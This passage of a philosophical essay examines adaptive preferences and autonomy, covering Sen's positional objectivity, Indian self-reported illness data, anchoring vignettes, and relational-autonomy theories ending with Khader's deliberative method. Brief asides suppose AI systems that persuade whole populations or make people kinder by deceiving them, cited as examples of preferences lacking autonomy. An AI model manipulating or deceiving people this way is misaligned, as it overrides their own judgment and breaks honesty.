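A terrified man sees someone holding a rolled umbrella and takes it for a gun. If his position is simply facing a person with an umbrella in good light, his observation is not positionally objective, because most people in that position would see an umbrella. If his position also includes his terror, his observation may be positionally objective, since others equally frightened might make the same mistake.

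This is a problem for anyone using the idea as a test, because if everything people observe has causes, an assessor can make any observation positionally objective by including all its causes in the position. Even the racist's conviction would qualify, from the position of someone with exactly his mental habits.

Sen illustrates the choice with a society that reserves certain skilled occupations for men. Many of its members believe that women are worse at these skills. Living there may well make people more likely to believe this, but it doesn't force them to, and other members hold the opposite view. The belief is therefore not positionally objective from the position of living in that society. It becomes so only if the position also includes a particular education, particular conditioning and a tendency to conform. Sen concludes that criticism of the belief can come from inside the society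 as well as from outsiders.

He gives no general rule for how much to include in a person's position. An assessor could sensibly include circumstances that limit the evidence people can get, and leave out the attitudes she is trying to assess. If she is assessing someone's belief that women can't do skilled work, she would include the fact that he has never seen a woman do it. She would leave out his disposition to think women incapable of it, because that is the belief she is assessing.

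The same rule applies to people raised by persuasive AI. If their position includes everything the systems taught them to feel, all their approval counts as positionally objective, but this only means that the persuasion worked. An assessor learns more by asking whether anyone with the same access to information disagrees. If nobody does, she still can't tell whether the information or the persuasion explains the agreement.

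### Kerala, Bihar and the United States

Sen applied the idea to a puzzle in Indian health statistics. At the time of his 1992 lecture, life expectancy was more than 70 years in the southern state of Kerala, compared with an Indian average of 57. Yet Kerala had by far the highest rate of reported illness in the country. In Bihar and Uttar Pradesh, two poor northern states, people reported very little illness but died at very high rates.

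Sen attributes this to Kerala's much higher literacy and its public health services, which were the most extensive in India. People who see doctors regularly tend to be healthier, but they also learn about more of their ailments, so reported illness can rise while actual illness falls. Christopher Murray and Lincoln Chen extended the comparison to the United States, disease by disease. For most illnesses, Kerala's reported rates were much higher than those in the rest of India, and American rates were higher still. Taken literally, the reports would imply that the United States was the least healthy of these places and Bihar one of the healthiest.

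The difference within India has lasted. According to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*, the numbers of people reporting illness, per 1,000, were:

| | 1995 | 2004 | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 112 | 266 | 370 | 294 |
| India | 56 | 95 | 106 | 79 |

*Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) similarly finds that Kerala stayed well above the national average and Bihar well below it, although the surveys changed their definitions of ill health over the years. This stable ranking is unlikely to be chance, but it has more than one possible explanation, because a population that lives longer has more old people, who have more chronic disease. Kerala's rate more than doubled between 1995 and 2004, which ageing alone could hardly explain, though changes in the survey might account for some of the increase.

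### Women who report little illness

Sen found a similar mismatch when he compared Indian men and women. From a few months old until the age of 35 or 40, females had higher death rates than males. Yet women typically reported no more illness than men, and sometimes much less. He attributes this low reporting partly to women's lack of education and partly to their accepting more discomfort as normal.

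His most striking example is the 1944 survey of Bengal widows and widowers that Begon also uses. Hardly any widows said they were in "indifferent" health, whereas widowers complained of it "massively". Begon's percentages combine "indifferent" with "ill", but the distinction matters because "indifferent" is vaguer and so depends more on what a person expects. A widow who assumes women her age are always tired may not count her own tiredness as indifferent health. If most of the widowers had said they were ill, their answers could more easily have reflected a difference in disease. Even so, one survey taken after a famine is limited evidence for a general claim about women's perceptions.

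Women's views of inequality raise the same difficulty. Researchers who asked rural Indian women about inequality typically found no strong sense of unfairness. Some commentators inferred that there was no real inequality, and that asking about it introduced an alien idea into a harmonious society. Sen answers that women fared worse than men in rates of death, literacy and nutrition-related disease. In his 1987 paper, he adds that inequalities often survive "by making allies out of the deprived".

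Women's perceptions can change with their work. Sen cites a study by Zarina Bhatty of women who made cigarettes in Allahabad. The work gave most of them more money to spend and more say in spending it, and they clearly saw what it contributed to the family. Maria Mies studied lace makers in Narsapur who worked at home. Their lace sold on the world market, but they regarded making it as a spare-time supplement to their husbands' work. Both groups earned money, so the form of the work seems to matter as well as the income.

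Mistaken perceptions can also make people worse off. Indian women and girls used hospitals less than men and boys did, even in major cities, so they reported less illness and were more vulnerable to disease. Sen expects a woman who places little value on her own well-being to get a worse share of what her household has. Her silence may therefore be one of the causes of her bad health, even if a government treats it as a sign of good health.

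### Whether disadvantaged people report less illness

If disadvantaged people tend to overlook their illnesses, surveys should make them look healthier than they are, and perhaps healthier than people with more education. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) checked this in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, using nationally representative Indian data from the National Family Health Survey of 1998–99 and the National Sample Surveys of 1995–96 and 2004. After adjusting for other characteristics, they found that people with no education reported more ill health than the most educated people on four measures: any illness, sickness in the last 15 days, sickness in the last year, and poor self-rated health. They concluded that researchers should be less dismissive of self-reports.

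The finding is evidence against the simple claim that poor and uneducated people do not notice that they are ill, but it doesn't show that they report all their illness. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of people without schooling are ill and half of them say so, while 15% of graduates are ill and all of them say so. The survey would record 20% and 15%. The less educated group would correctly appear sicker, but by 5 percentage points instead of 25. The finding is also compatible with Sen's comparison of states, since uneducated people could report more illness than educated people within both Kerala and Bihar while people in Kerala reported more overall than people in Bihar.

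Other evidence conflicts with Subramanian's result. Prinja, Jeyashree and colleagues (2015), in *Wealth related inequalities in self reported morbidity*, note that rich people report more illness than poor people, although objective measures suggest that the poor are less healthy. The results may differ because this one compares people by wealth instead of education, or because the questions and adjustments differ. Neither result can settle the dispute, because both compare people's reports with their social position rather than with a medical examination.

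### Chronic disease as a rival explanation

Prinja and colleagues examined whether rich people report more illness because they have more of it. As countries develop, chronic conditions such as heart disease and diabetes gradually replace infections as the main causes of illness, a change called the *epidemiological transition*. Early on, chronic disease is more common among the rich because of how they live. Later it spreads to the poor, who may still have more infections as well. The researchers used data on Bihar and Kerala from the 60th round of the National Sample Survey to model which characteristics predicted reported illness.

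This explanation also makes Sen's contrast between illness and death less puzzling. A man with diabetes may report it in every survey for twenty years, while a child who dies of an infection within a week will probably never appear in a survey as ill. A population can therefore have high death rates and little illness on any given day without anyone misjudging their health. But chronic disease can't easily explain why women who die at higher rates than men report less illness, unless the women's illnesses are also shorter.

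People's reports of their own health may also be inaccurate. Surveys usually measure chronic disease by asking people whether they have it, and those who have never been tested may not know. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports with their diagnostic test results. The reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. Vellakkal, Millett and Basu (2015) warn that relying on self-reports may miss the most disease among people of low socioeconomic status. If so, surveys could exaggerate how concentrated chronic disease is among the rich.

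### Asking people to value the same illnesses

In *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023) asked 2,311 adults in five Indian states to value states of health that were described to them. Each description covered mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each at one of five levels from no problems to extreme problems.

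Respondents made a *time trade-off*. They imagined living for ten years in the described state, and interviewers varied the number of years in perfect health offered as an alternative until the respondent found the two equally good. Someone who thinks seven years in perfect health are as good as ten years in the state gives that state a value of 0.7. Each respondent valued ten states, from very mild to the most severe.

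The values people gave to health states did not differ significantly by wealth, education, occupation, sex, or urban or rural residence. They did differ by age, religion, state of residence, type of family, number of dependants, use of tobacco or alcohol, and current illness. People with chronic ailments valued the same health state 0.051 lower than healthy people did, equivalent to giving up about six more months out of ten years to avoid it. If illness had made them more tolerant of illness, as adaptation to disability often seems to do, one would expect their values to be higher. Jyani and colleagues concluded that positional objectivity plays no role in how people value health, and that reported illness therefore reflects actual illness.

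The study is good evidence that rich and poor Indians do not value described illnesses very differently, but the conclusion about reported illness does not follow. Sen's main explanation was that people without schooling or doctors are less able to recognize their own illnesses. The study does not test this, because an interviewer who says "imagine that you have severe pain and cannot wash yourself" has already told the respondent what is wrong. A woman could value that state exactly as a doctor would and still not know that her breathlessness came from lung disease.

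The differences by state also fit Sen's account better than the conclusion suggests. People in Gujarat and Tamil Nadu rated the same illnesses as worse than people in Odisha and Uttar Pradesh did. Sen had noted little reported illness and high mortality in several states, including Uttar Pradesh, where people seem to have been more tolerant of the same conditions. A person's position includes their state of residence, age and current illness, so it is odd to find such differences and then reject positional objectivity altogether.

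A smaller problem is that the researchers left out 301 interviews at the request of respondents who had not understood the task. If these people had less schooling than the rest, which seems likely, the study provides less evidence about the people whose perceptions most concerned Sen.

### Anchoring vignettes

Two people in the same condition may describe it differently because they have different standards for "good" health. Researchers use *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary people, to detect this. Respondents rate their own condition and then the people in the vignettes on the same scale. Because everyone rates the same imaginary people, differences in those ratings can show that respondents use the scale differently.

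Suppose a clerk in Kerala and a labourer in Bihar rate how well they and three imaginary people can get about, from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). The figures are invented:

| | Clerk's rating | Labourer's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Own condition | 5 | 6 |
| Anil, who gets breathless on steep hills | 7 | 9 |
| Bina, who has to rest on the way to the market | 4 | 7 |
| Chandra, who can't cross a room without help | 2 | 3 |

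The labourer rates himself 6 and the clerk rates himself 5, so the labourer appears slightly better off. But the clerk places himself between Anil and Bina, while the labourer places himself between Bina and Chandra. If both have used the scale consistently, the labourer has more trouble getting about than the clerk and a lower standard for what counts as good.

Researchers can do the same for thousands of people with a statistical model. In the model, each respondent has cut-off points at which "bad" becomes "fair" and "fair" becomes "good". The vignettes hold the condition fixed, so researchers can use systematic differences in how groups rate them to estimate how far the groups' cut-offs differ. They can then adjust everyone's ratings of their own health to a common set of cut-offs.

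This depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people judge themselves by the standard they apply to the characters. It would fail if the labourer thought a stranger who had to rest on the way to market was in poor condition, but excused the same trouble in himself as normal for his age. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands each description as the same level of the same problem. It would fail if the clerk imagined Bina walking two hundred metres to the market and the labourer imagined her walking five kilometres. Researchers can test the first assumption by measuring how well respondents walk. They can look for failures of the second by checking whether people rank the characters in the same order, although people may agree on the order and still picture different conditions.

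Vignettes correct for differences in the standards people use to rate their health, but not for disease they haven't noticed. If the labourer has high blood pressure and doesn't know it, his answers won't reveal it. Vignettes also can't show whose standard is right. If everyone in a district thinks Bina is doing well, the method will make their answers comparable with each other, but the health ministry won't learn from them whether Bina needs a doctor.

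### What remains of Sen's explanation

Sen was right that comparing reported illness between populations can be seriously misleading. Diagnostic tests show that many Indians have diseases they don't report, and Kerala is clearly healthier than Bihar judging by death rates. But the evidence doesn't establish how much of the gap in reported illness between the two states comes from perception and how much from longer lives and chronic disease. It also doesn't support a general rule that poor people under-report. An assessor who added a fixed amount to every poor group's reported illness would have no good basis for the amount, and in some surveys would exaggerate a difference the reports already showed.

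The evidence is more useful for interpreting particular answers. If people in a deprived position often overlook illness, their silence is weak evidence that they are well, but that is no reason to doubt them when they report being ill. The health ministry in the district without clean water should therefore act on complaints and also investigate when residents don't complain, ideally by testing a sample of residents and asking the same people about their health. It could then use the difference between the two results to judge how far to trust the rest of the survey.

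### Why the test does not carry over to values

A widow who says she is well may turn out to be anaemic when her blood is tested, but no test can show that she is wrong to care more about her children's health than her own. Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from her *agency*, meaning her pursuit of all her goals, including those that don't improve her own well-being. The widow may be succeeding as an agent while her health gets worse, without being mistaken about either.

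An assessor who shows that conditioning has made a woman satisfied also learns little about what she values. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, points out that there is nothing puzzling about a person who has learned to be happy without something she still values. Like Watson, he also distinguishes desiring from valuing. The assessor therefore still has to ask what the woman thinks is worth having.

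People's positions can also properly affect their values, which makes self-reports harder to check. If two people disagree about the diameter of the moon, at least one of them is wrong. But Sen argues that Othello, who has strangled Desdemona, cannot regard her death as others are free to, because he is responsible for it. An assessor who averaged his view with everyone else's would lose something true. So when people in different positions value things differently, she can't assume that one of them is wrong.

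People can still scrutinize values from more than one position. Sen mentions Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined outsider who considers everyone's point of view, and contrasts it with theories of justice in which the people affected reach a fair agreement among themselves. These methods could give different answers. A doctor can check whether her view of a patient was better than the patient's own by seeing what happens to the patient, but no later event will show in the same way that the spectator was right.

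We can still test any factual belief on which a value rests. In Sen's society that reserves skilled work for men, someone may defend the rule by saying that women can't learn the skills. Employers could train some women and find out. If the women did well, he would have to give up that argument, but he might then say that the work should go to men anyway, and no further training scheme could refute that. The woman who eats last is in a similar position. She accepts that hunger made her collapse in the fields and still thinks she ought to eat less than her sons, so the nutrition officer has no mistake about her health left to correct.

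## Looking at relationships, options and the justice of the causes

When no factual mistakes remain to correct, an assessor can still ask who controls the person, what other options they had, and whether anyone wronged them in a way that shaped what they want. Like Nussbaum's list, these tests need a standard of what is good or just, but most apply it to people's relationships, options or past without limiting what people may want.

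Several of these tests come from feminist work on *relational autonomy*, a loose term for any theory that considers how relationships and social position affect people's ability to govern themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* distinguishes causal theories from constitutive ones. Causal theories hold that oppression can damage the skills that autonomy requires, such as imagination. On a constitutive theory, certain social conditions are part of autonomy itself, so two women with the same thoughts may differ in autonomy because only one could leave her marriage.

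### A wife who always defers

Many of these theorists discuss Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, entertains his guests and moves to a new city for his job. She seldom forms interests of her own, and she considers those she has less important than his. She does not do this in exchange for his deference in other matters. Yet she seems wholehearted about deferring, so she would pass Frankfurt's endorsement test.

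Other tests depend on facts Hill leaves out, so suppose the wife, Ruth, had parents who punished her whenever she asked for anything for herself but never punished her brothers for doing so. In her twenties she lived alone and worked as a surveyor. She was offered a promotion and thought seriously about staying single before choosing a traditional marriage. Her husband now controls all their money and decides where they live, and no employer in their town hires married women. When friends criticize her way of life, she defends it readily.

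### Who is in control

Marina Oshana holds that autonomous people have actual power and authority over the important matters in their lives. A medieval serf lacks this because his lord controls most of what he does. Oshana also imagines a woman living under the Taliban who is not allowed to support herself, cannot travel without a male relative, and has no say in her children's schooling. Even if she approves of her life, she lacks autonomy because she can follow her own plans only while other people allow it. Oshana writes that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". Ruth fails the test for the same reason.

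People's preferences don't affect the result of this test. Oshana considers a newly released prisoner who would rather go back to prison. In her view, if he is mentally competent, he is autonomous for as long as he is free. An assessor can therefore apply much of the test by looking at bank accounts, hiring rules and divorce law.

But someone can lack control over her life and still have opinions of her own. Diana Meyers points out that some people thrive on defying the norms of an oppressive society. Ruth might have wanted the same marriage even if her husband had shared the money. Her failing Oshana's test shows that her husband could keep the arrangement going without her approval, but not that the arrangement produced her approval.

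### Norms that nobody can accept autonomously

In "Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition" (2000), Stoljar argued that people cannot autonomously accept some oppressive norms. One example, from the philosopher Paul Benson, is an eighteen-year-old student who does well in her studies and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a great deal of time and money trying to get it. She may have reflected on this and endorsed it, but she has accepted a false standard that ties a woman's worth to her appearance. On Stoljar's view, no amount of reflection makes a preference based on that standard her own.

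Ruth fails this test if she defers because she believes that wives matter less than husbands. If she defers because she enjoys looking after someone, an assessor needs another reason to discount her approval. Susan Babbitt doubts that more information would change the mind of a woman who holds this belief about wives. Such a woman could know all the relevant facts, reason well about them and still choose deference, because she sees inferiority as part of who she is.

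Critics object that people can govern themselves and still be wrong. A landlord may sincerely believe that his tenants deserve to be poor, and few people would deny that this false and oppressive belief is his own. An assessor could restrict the test to norms that demean the people who accept them, but she would then have to explain why a false belief about oneself is less one's own than a false belief about other people. The most promising explanation is that others imposed the belief about oneself, but that concerns its origin, not its content.

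### Standing to answer for oneself

Benson himself sets a weaker requirement in his later work, where autonomous people may hold any values, provided that they regard themselves as competent and worthy to answer for what they do. He describes an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her temperament as a sign of mental instability. She trusts him and the science he cites, so she loses confidence in her own judgment without resisting the change. She can still reason well and would probably pass Christman's 1991 test, but Benson thinks she has lost the sense of her own worth that autonomy requires.

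Catriona Mackenzie similarly requires people to regard themselves as entitled to speak for themselves, and adds that they can sustain this attitude only if others recognize it. Andrea Westlund looks for readiness to respond to criticism. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept subordination, but only one will engage with critics. Westlund counts that woman as autonomous even if no critic ever persuades her.

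Ruth passes these tests because she answers her friends in her own voice. She would fail if she referred every question to her husband. The requirement is useful because an assessor can notice such deference in an interview. But the student worried about her looks may be self-assured when she explains why the fashion industry's standards apply to her. Stoljar objects that people who have embraced an oppressive norm often have enough confidence to defend it. The requirement therefore works best for people whom subordination has made unsure of themselves, and poorly for people who have come to believe in their subordination.

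### What else she could have chosen

Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, places requirements on the options a person has, but not on the option she prefers. She calls this an *indirectly substantive* account of autonomy. A preference counts as autonomous if the person has kept it after reflecting on it in light of genuinely valuable alternatives, even if what she prefers has no value.

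The account avoids the disrespect that Terlazzo found in Nussbaum's list, because no way of life fails the test in itself, and any failure is due to the woman's circumstances.

Ruth passes, because she had a home and a career of her own when she chose to marry. A neighbour who married at fifteen would fail, even if she had the same kind of marriage and defended it in the same words. Both women would fail Oshana's test, because both now live under their husbands' control.

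The assessor still has to decide which alternatives are valuable. Suppose a woman chose between two strict religious orders, both of which she thought worth joining. An assessor who thinks neither has any value must call her choice non-autonomous, however carefully she made it. People can also have options that they cannot take seriously. If Ruth's parents had made an independent life unthinkable to her, her flat and her promotion would have made little difference.

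### Whether injustice shaped the preference

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, turns to the causes of a preference. He first asks which alternatives the person prefers the option to. John Stuart Mill thought the state should not forcibly suppress polygamy among Mormons, since the women took part voluntarily. One of these women might prefer becoming a man's third wife to staying single in her community, but think an equal marriage would be better still. She has chosen the best of her bad options, and her consent does not justify her lack of better ones. Enoch's test applies to a woman who has come to prefer being a third wife even to an equal marriage, because she could not have an equal marriage.

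Enoch holds that such a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice shaped it, whether or not the person endorses it. His conditions are:

- The injustice normally has to wrong the person herself, by violating her rights.
- It has to shape the preference in an appropriate way. If kidnappers lock someone in a room with a piano and she comes to love playing, the injustice of the kidnapping is incidental to her love of the piano.
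- The assessor must be able to identify the injustice without citing the very loss of autonomy she is trying to establish.
- The person must not have made the preference her own since then, perhaps by understanding how she got it and endorsing it anyway.

Enoch treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The more serious the injustice and the larger its part in causing a preference, the less autonomous the preference is. A preference that passes the test may still not be fully autonomous, because false beliefs or inner conflict can also reduce autonomy. Enoch admits that he has no precise account of the "appropriate way", and relies on the fact that we can often recognize the odd cases.

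He gives three reasons for looking at causes rather than content. First, a woman might go hungry for her husband purely out of love in a society where nobody expected it, and her choice could be fully her own. Second, the usual examples of women who go hungry owe much of their force to the oppressive societies in which the women's preferences formed. Third, if someone used unjust means to replace another person's bad preferences with good ones, the new preferences would still lack autonomy, as they would if an AI system made people kinder by deceiving them.

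Ruth's parents wronged her by punishing her for wants they allowed in her brothers, and the punishment taught her to put herself last. She therefore fails Enoch's test to some degree, unless she came to endorse her deference as her own during her years alone. This exception depends on whether she understood what her parents had done and whether their treatment of her also led her to endorse it. Enoch leaves open exactly what such an endorsement requires.

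The results of the tests depend on different facts. If Ruth's husband gave her half the money and an equal say, and employers began to hire her, she could pass Oshana's test at once, but her result on Enoch's would stay the same. If her parents had treated all their children fairly, she might pass Enoch's test and still fail Oshana's. Oshana's test is more useful for identifying people who are under someone else's power, and Enoch's for judging whether Ruth's approval is evidence in favour of her marriage.

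### Pettigrew's objections to the injustice test

*When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew, 2024) offers a counterexample. A gay man in a violently homophobic society values self-sufficiency, but he cannot end the attacks and police intimidation by himself. He grudgingly joins a group of activists and gradually comes to prefer working with them, and would now choose to do so even if he could succeed alone. Injustice towards him shaped this preference, yet it seems to be his own. Enoch could answer that the man has since made it his own, but this answer would need a fuller account of how people do that.

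Pettigrew's other objection is that the test may be circular. He imagines a society that offers women caring roles and rewards men for pursuing their own interests. Men and women develop moderate preferences to match, and the society satisfies those preferences. Whether this society is unjust seems to depend partly on whether it satisfies the preferences that aren't suspect. But on Enoch's account, which preferences are suspect depends on whether the society is unjust.

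An assessor can often avoid the circularity by finding a separate injustice. If the society bars women from other work, for example, the assessor can object to that without first judging anyone's preferences. This is harder when a society feeds, educates and protects everyone, and has merely persuaded them to like what it provides. To apply Enoch's test to a civilization persuaded by AI, an assessor would have to find a separate wrong, such as lying to people or hiding evidence from them.

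More recently, Pettigrew's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) argues that it matters exactly how a preference was formed. Holt never wanted children but has one because of unjust social pressure, and comes to value parenthood by paying close attention to the child. Pettigrew thinks that Holt's consent to a second child would be fully effective. He contrasts Holt with someone whose family punished her for wanting things, and who became selfless because that was safer than pretending to be. Punishment leaves people little room to decide for themselves what to want, while a society that shows people only one view of what is valuable leaves them the room but not the resources. People who come to value something by paying attention to it have more of both.

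On this account, Ruth's deference deserves less weight if she learned it to avoid punishment than if she came to value it while caring for her husband. But attention offers less protection if someone else controls what people see. Holt got to know an actual child, with all the tedium that involves, whereas a skilled persuader could show people only the appealing parts of a way of life.

### Women who bargain

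Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, warns Western feminists against two imaginary figures. The "prisoner of patriarchy" submits to her culture's practices only because others force her, and the "dupe of patriarchy" believes in all of them. Narayan finds neither among the Pirzada women, members of a Sufi Muslim community in India who live in seclusion and veil in public. They complain that the burqa makes them faint in hot weather and trip into drains. They joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes, and they know that seclusion has limited their education. But many also regard these practices as part of who they are, and they care about their reputations. Some find the burqa handy for slipping out to the cinema unrecognized.

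Narayan describes such women as choosing a "bundle of elements" that they lack the power to take apart. They are bargaining within constraints, and she thinks outsiders should see both the constraints and the choice. Strict tests of autonomy may lead officials to conclude that such choices deserve no respect. She therefore proposes a very thin standard for limiting state coercion. A choice is autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without outright coercion by others. Ruth's choice meets this standard, provided that nobody literally forces her. Narayan also argues that a state exposes women to surveillance and terror when it compels them to unveil, much as it does when it compels them to veil.

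Khader (2020) extends the objection in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*. If good social conditions are part of autonomy, oppressed people are by definition less autonomous in that respect than the people who dominate them. Yet respect for autonomy is the usual reason not to override someone's decisions. Officials could even claim to increase people's autonomy by forcing new opportunities on them, while overlooking what those people lose.

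Khader's example is Lydia, a lawyer and woman of colour who straightens her hair and takes care to seem agreeable because her career depends on it. These habits help keep oppressive expectations in place, but she could lose good cases and promotions if she gave them up. If Lydia has also come to enjoy the habits, a policy that took them away would deprive her of something she cares about, even if it gave women more options in the long run.

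Oshana replies that social conditions reduce people's autonomy, and that saying so does them no further harm. But she accepts that strong paternalism is sometimes justified. Stoljar would offer women opportunities to act differently but not force anyone to take them. Mackenzie separates three dimensions of autonomy: having opportunities, having the skills to govern oneself, and regarding oneself as entitled to do so. A woman may lack only the opportunities, in which case a policy can supply them without treating her as incompetent.

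Khader answers that if self-government and opportunities are both parts of autonomy, Mackenzie still has to explain why officials may not trade a woman's self-government for more opportunities. She also asks what anyone gains by calling opportunities "autonomy". This point is useful to an assessor, who can report that Ruth has too few options without saying that she does not govern herself.

Enoch does not think his test insults anyone, since any fault lies with the people who committed the injustice. He adds that a lack of autonomy is never in itself a reason to interfere, and that taking away the best of someone's bad options wrongs them further. But he accepts a conclusion he calls dangerous: when injustice has shaped a choice, the usual autonomy-based reason for not interfering with it weakens and may disappear. Because it is hard to tell from outside whether a woman has adapted or is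 bargaining, officials could misjudge her history and do what Narayan and Khader fear.

Narayan's thin standard is a sensible safeguard against such officials, but it gives little guidance on how far approval supports an arrangement. Her idea of bundles helps more with that, and it fits Enoch's question about which alternatives people prefer their choice to. A Pirzada woman who wants her family's good opinion and hates the heat has accepted veiling as a whole without necessarily approving of each part. An assessor could ask Ruth which parts of her marriage she would keep if she could change the rest. Ruth might want to go on choosing her husband's favourite clothes but also have her own bank account.

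## Khader's method: deliberating with the people concerned

Asking Ruth which parts of her marriage she would keep gives her a say in working out what is wrong with it. Khader builds a procedure she calls *deliberative perfectionism* on conversations like this in her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, which is mainly about poor women in the global South and the organizations that try to help them. Perfectionists hold that public institutions may promote good lives and need not stay neutral about what a good life is. Khader's perfectionism is deliberative because a development worker begins with only a rough idea of what people need and works out the rest with them.

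### Three conditions

The procedure is for what Khader calls *inappropriately adaptive preferences*. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her definition, which has three conditions:

- the preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing;
- it formed under conditions that are not conducive to basic flourishing;
- we believe that the person might be persuaded to change it after scrutinizing it and encountering better conditions.

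Khader had already argued in 2009 that procedural tests pick out the wrong preferences, so her definition has no requirement about how well the person reasons.

To apply the first condition, a worker has to establish what someone prefers and how that preference affects her. Suppose a woman takes the smallest share of every meal. By weighing her and recording what everyone eats, the worker can show that the small share leaves her undernourished, but not that she prefers it, since she may only be putting up with it. The reviewer thinks Khader should have distinguished choices from preferences more carefully. The distinction matters here because the condition concerns preferences and a worker mostly sees choices.

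For the second condition, the worker needs to know whether the woman had enough food, safety and schooling when her preference formed, which she could learn from relatives or old district records. The worker does not have to show that hunger caused the preference. Khader avoids saying that bad conditions cause such preferences because she does not want to portray the people who have them as mere victims. Her condition is therefore easier to meet than Enoch's, which requires injustice to have shaped the preference. A monk who formed his preference for fasting while growing up during a famine would meet Khader's condition even if his reasons had nothing to do with the famine.

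The third condition can exclude the monk if he would keep fasting even through years of plenty and after thinking hard about the harm. Until conditions improve, a worker can only predict how someone would respond. The best evidence comes from similar people who have already gained what she lacks. Her hopes for her daughters and any small ways she already resists the arrangement are also useful evidence. Because the condition involves scrutiny, the worker can also learn a good deal by discussing her reasons for the preference with her.

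### A rough idea of flourishing

In her chapter of Drydyk and Keleher's *Routledge Handbook of Development Ethics* (2019), Khader describes an idea of flourishing that is minimal, vague, and reached through deliberation across cultures, unlike a detailed standard such as Nussbaum's list. Because the idea is minimal, it gives a development worker no reason to question someone merely for leading a dull or unambitious life. It is also vague enough that people can agree that everyone needs nourishment without agreeing on who should cook or when the family should eat.

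Vagueness also leaves the remedy open. Khader thinks a worker can know what is wrong with a preference without knowing which preference should replace it. In her example, a community may be able to end severe genital cutting by creating a new coming-of-age ritual that still celebrates adulthood but causes no injury. A worker who assumed the only alternative was no ritual might meet resistance from people who would gladly have given up the cutting.

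Khader expects every culture to have values that promote flourishing, so local people can often argue for change in their own terms. She also mentions human rights, whose values remain controversial but no longer belong to any one culture. In *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and "Other" Women's Power*, Khader (2017) offers a framework that rejects relativism, in answer to some Western feminists' view that recognizing the agency of women elsewhere means keeping quiet about their oppression.

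Khader also presumes that people do not usually desire what is bad for them. A worker who sees a woman acting against her own interests should therefore first look for another interest that the action serves. Khader contrasts this with the "adaptive self" view, on which deprived people generally stop wanting what is good for them or feeling entitled to it. She thinks they do so only selectively, and that a worker can build on the ways they still resist. The reviewer agrees but doubts that the philosophers Khader criticizes, including Nussbaum and Sen, overlooked this. Nussbaum noticed it in Jayamma, who defended her bodily integrity while accepting unequal pay.

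### What a worker can get wrong

When a worker suspects that someone has adaptive preferences, Khader wants the worker to talk with her, so that she can help diagnose them and decide what to do about them. A worker who has watched someone for a few days knows too little to judge, and the person herself knows what she would lose by behaving differently. Khader also expects plans to work better when the people concerned help make them.

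The review describes three mistakes that such a conversation can prevent. Khader calls one of them "psychologizing the structural", which means blaming a person's mindset for a problem caused by a lack of options. An agency that makes this mistake at Jayamma's kiln might teach the women to value themselves more when they need another employer.

Workers also fail to recognize trade-offs that circumstances have forced on people. They treat flourishing as a single quantity, although someone may have to give up one part of it to protect another. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection because insisting on a condom would anger her husband, on whom she depends for income and physical security. The reviewer finds the example odd because the woman seems to be choosing the lesser evil, since she might die of HIV later but starvation or assault could kill her sooner. On either reading,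 a leaflet about HIV would do little for her, because she already knows the risk and cannot avoid it without endangering her income and safety.

Finally, workers may mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for deprivation. For example, a worker might assume that three generations of a family share a house because they are poor, when they would still share it if they were rich. Asking the family what they would do with more money could reveal the mistake.

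In later work, Khader distinguishes complete adaptation from cases that look like it from outside. In *selective value distortion*, a person undervalues one good but otherwise has healthy values. In a forced trade-off, she may value everything she should but be unable to get it all. The table lists invented answers a woman might give when a worker asks why she eats so little.

| Kind of case | Her answer | Where the worker could start |
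|---|---|---|
| Wholly distorted outlook | "It doesn't matter what happens to me." | Her sense of her own worth, along with the food supply |
| Selective distortion | "I should earn and vote like a man, but women need less food." | The belief about food, using values she already has |
| Forced trade-off | "If I ask for more, my husband may throw me out." | Her dependence on her husband |
| Cultural difference | "I eat with my sisters at noon, and you only saw supper." | Nothing, if she is well nourished |

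*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* rejects Khader's view that forced trade-offs are adaptive preferences and reserves the term for psychological traits. The reviewer likewise asks why we should call a preference adaptive when only the choices are bad. The disagreement makes little difference to what should be done, because Khader would change only the person's conditions in such a case. It matters more to an assessor who has to weigh people's approval of an arrangement. A woman who eats little because she fears her husband has not approved of the arrangement, so the assessor would be wrong both to count her as a supporter and to discount her support as adapted.

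### Women who ate in secret

Khader's main illustration comes from the economist Bina Agarwal, who disputed Sen's view that many women in South Asia had come to believe they deserved less food than men. Agarwal argued that the women often complied only outwardly. Some went on secret picnics, and some pretended to be possessed by spirits to get forbidden foods. They had good reason to keep up appearances, because a wife's access to food and much else depended on her husband's favour.

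Suppose a development worker arrives in a village where clinic records show that women are thinner than men, and several wives say at a public meeting that men should eat first. She suspects that the wives' preference is inappropriately adaptive. If she inquired no further, she might organize a course to raise the women's self-esteem. Khader thinks such a course would be of little use to women who already objected to the inequality.

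The worker instead checks what the women eat. A few weigh more than the meals they describe would explain. She spends several weeks with them away from their husbands and in-laws, and eventually they tell her about the picnics. When she asks what would happen if a wife demanded an equal share at supper, they say the wife might lose her husband's support, and with it her claim on the family's grain in a bad year. They are giving up some food and bargaining power now for more secure food later, which is how Khader interprets the women in Agarwal's account.

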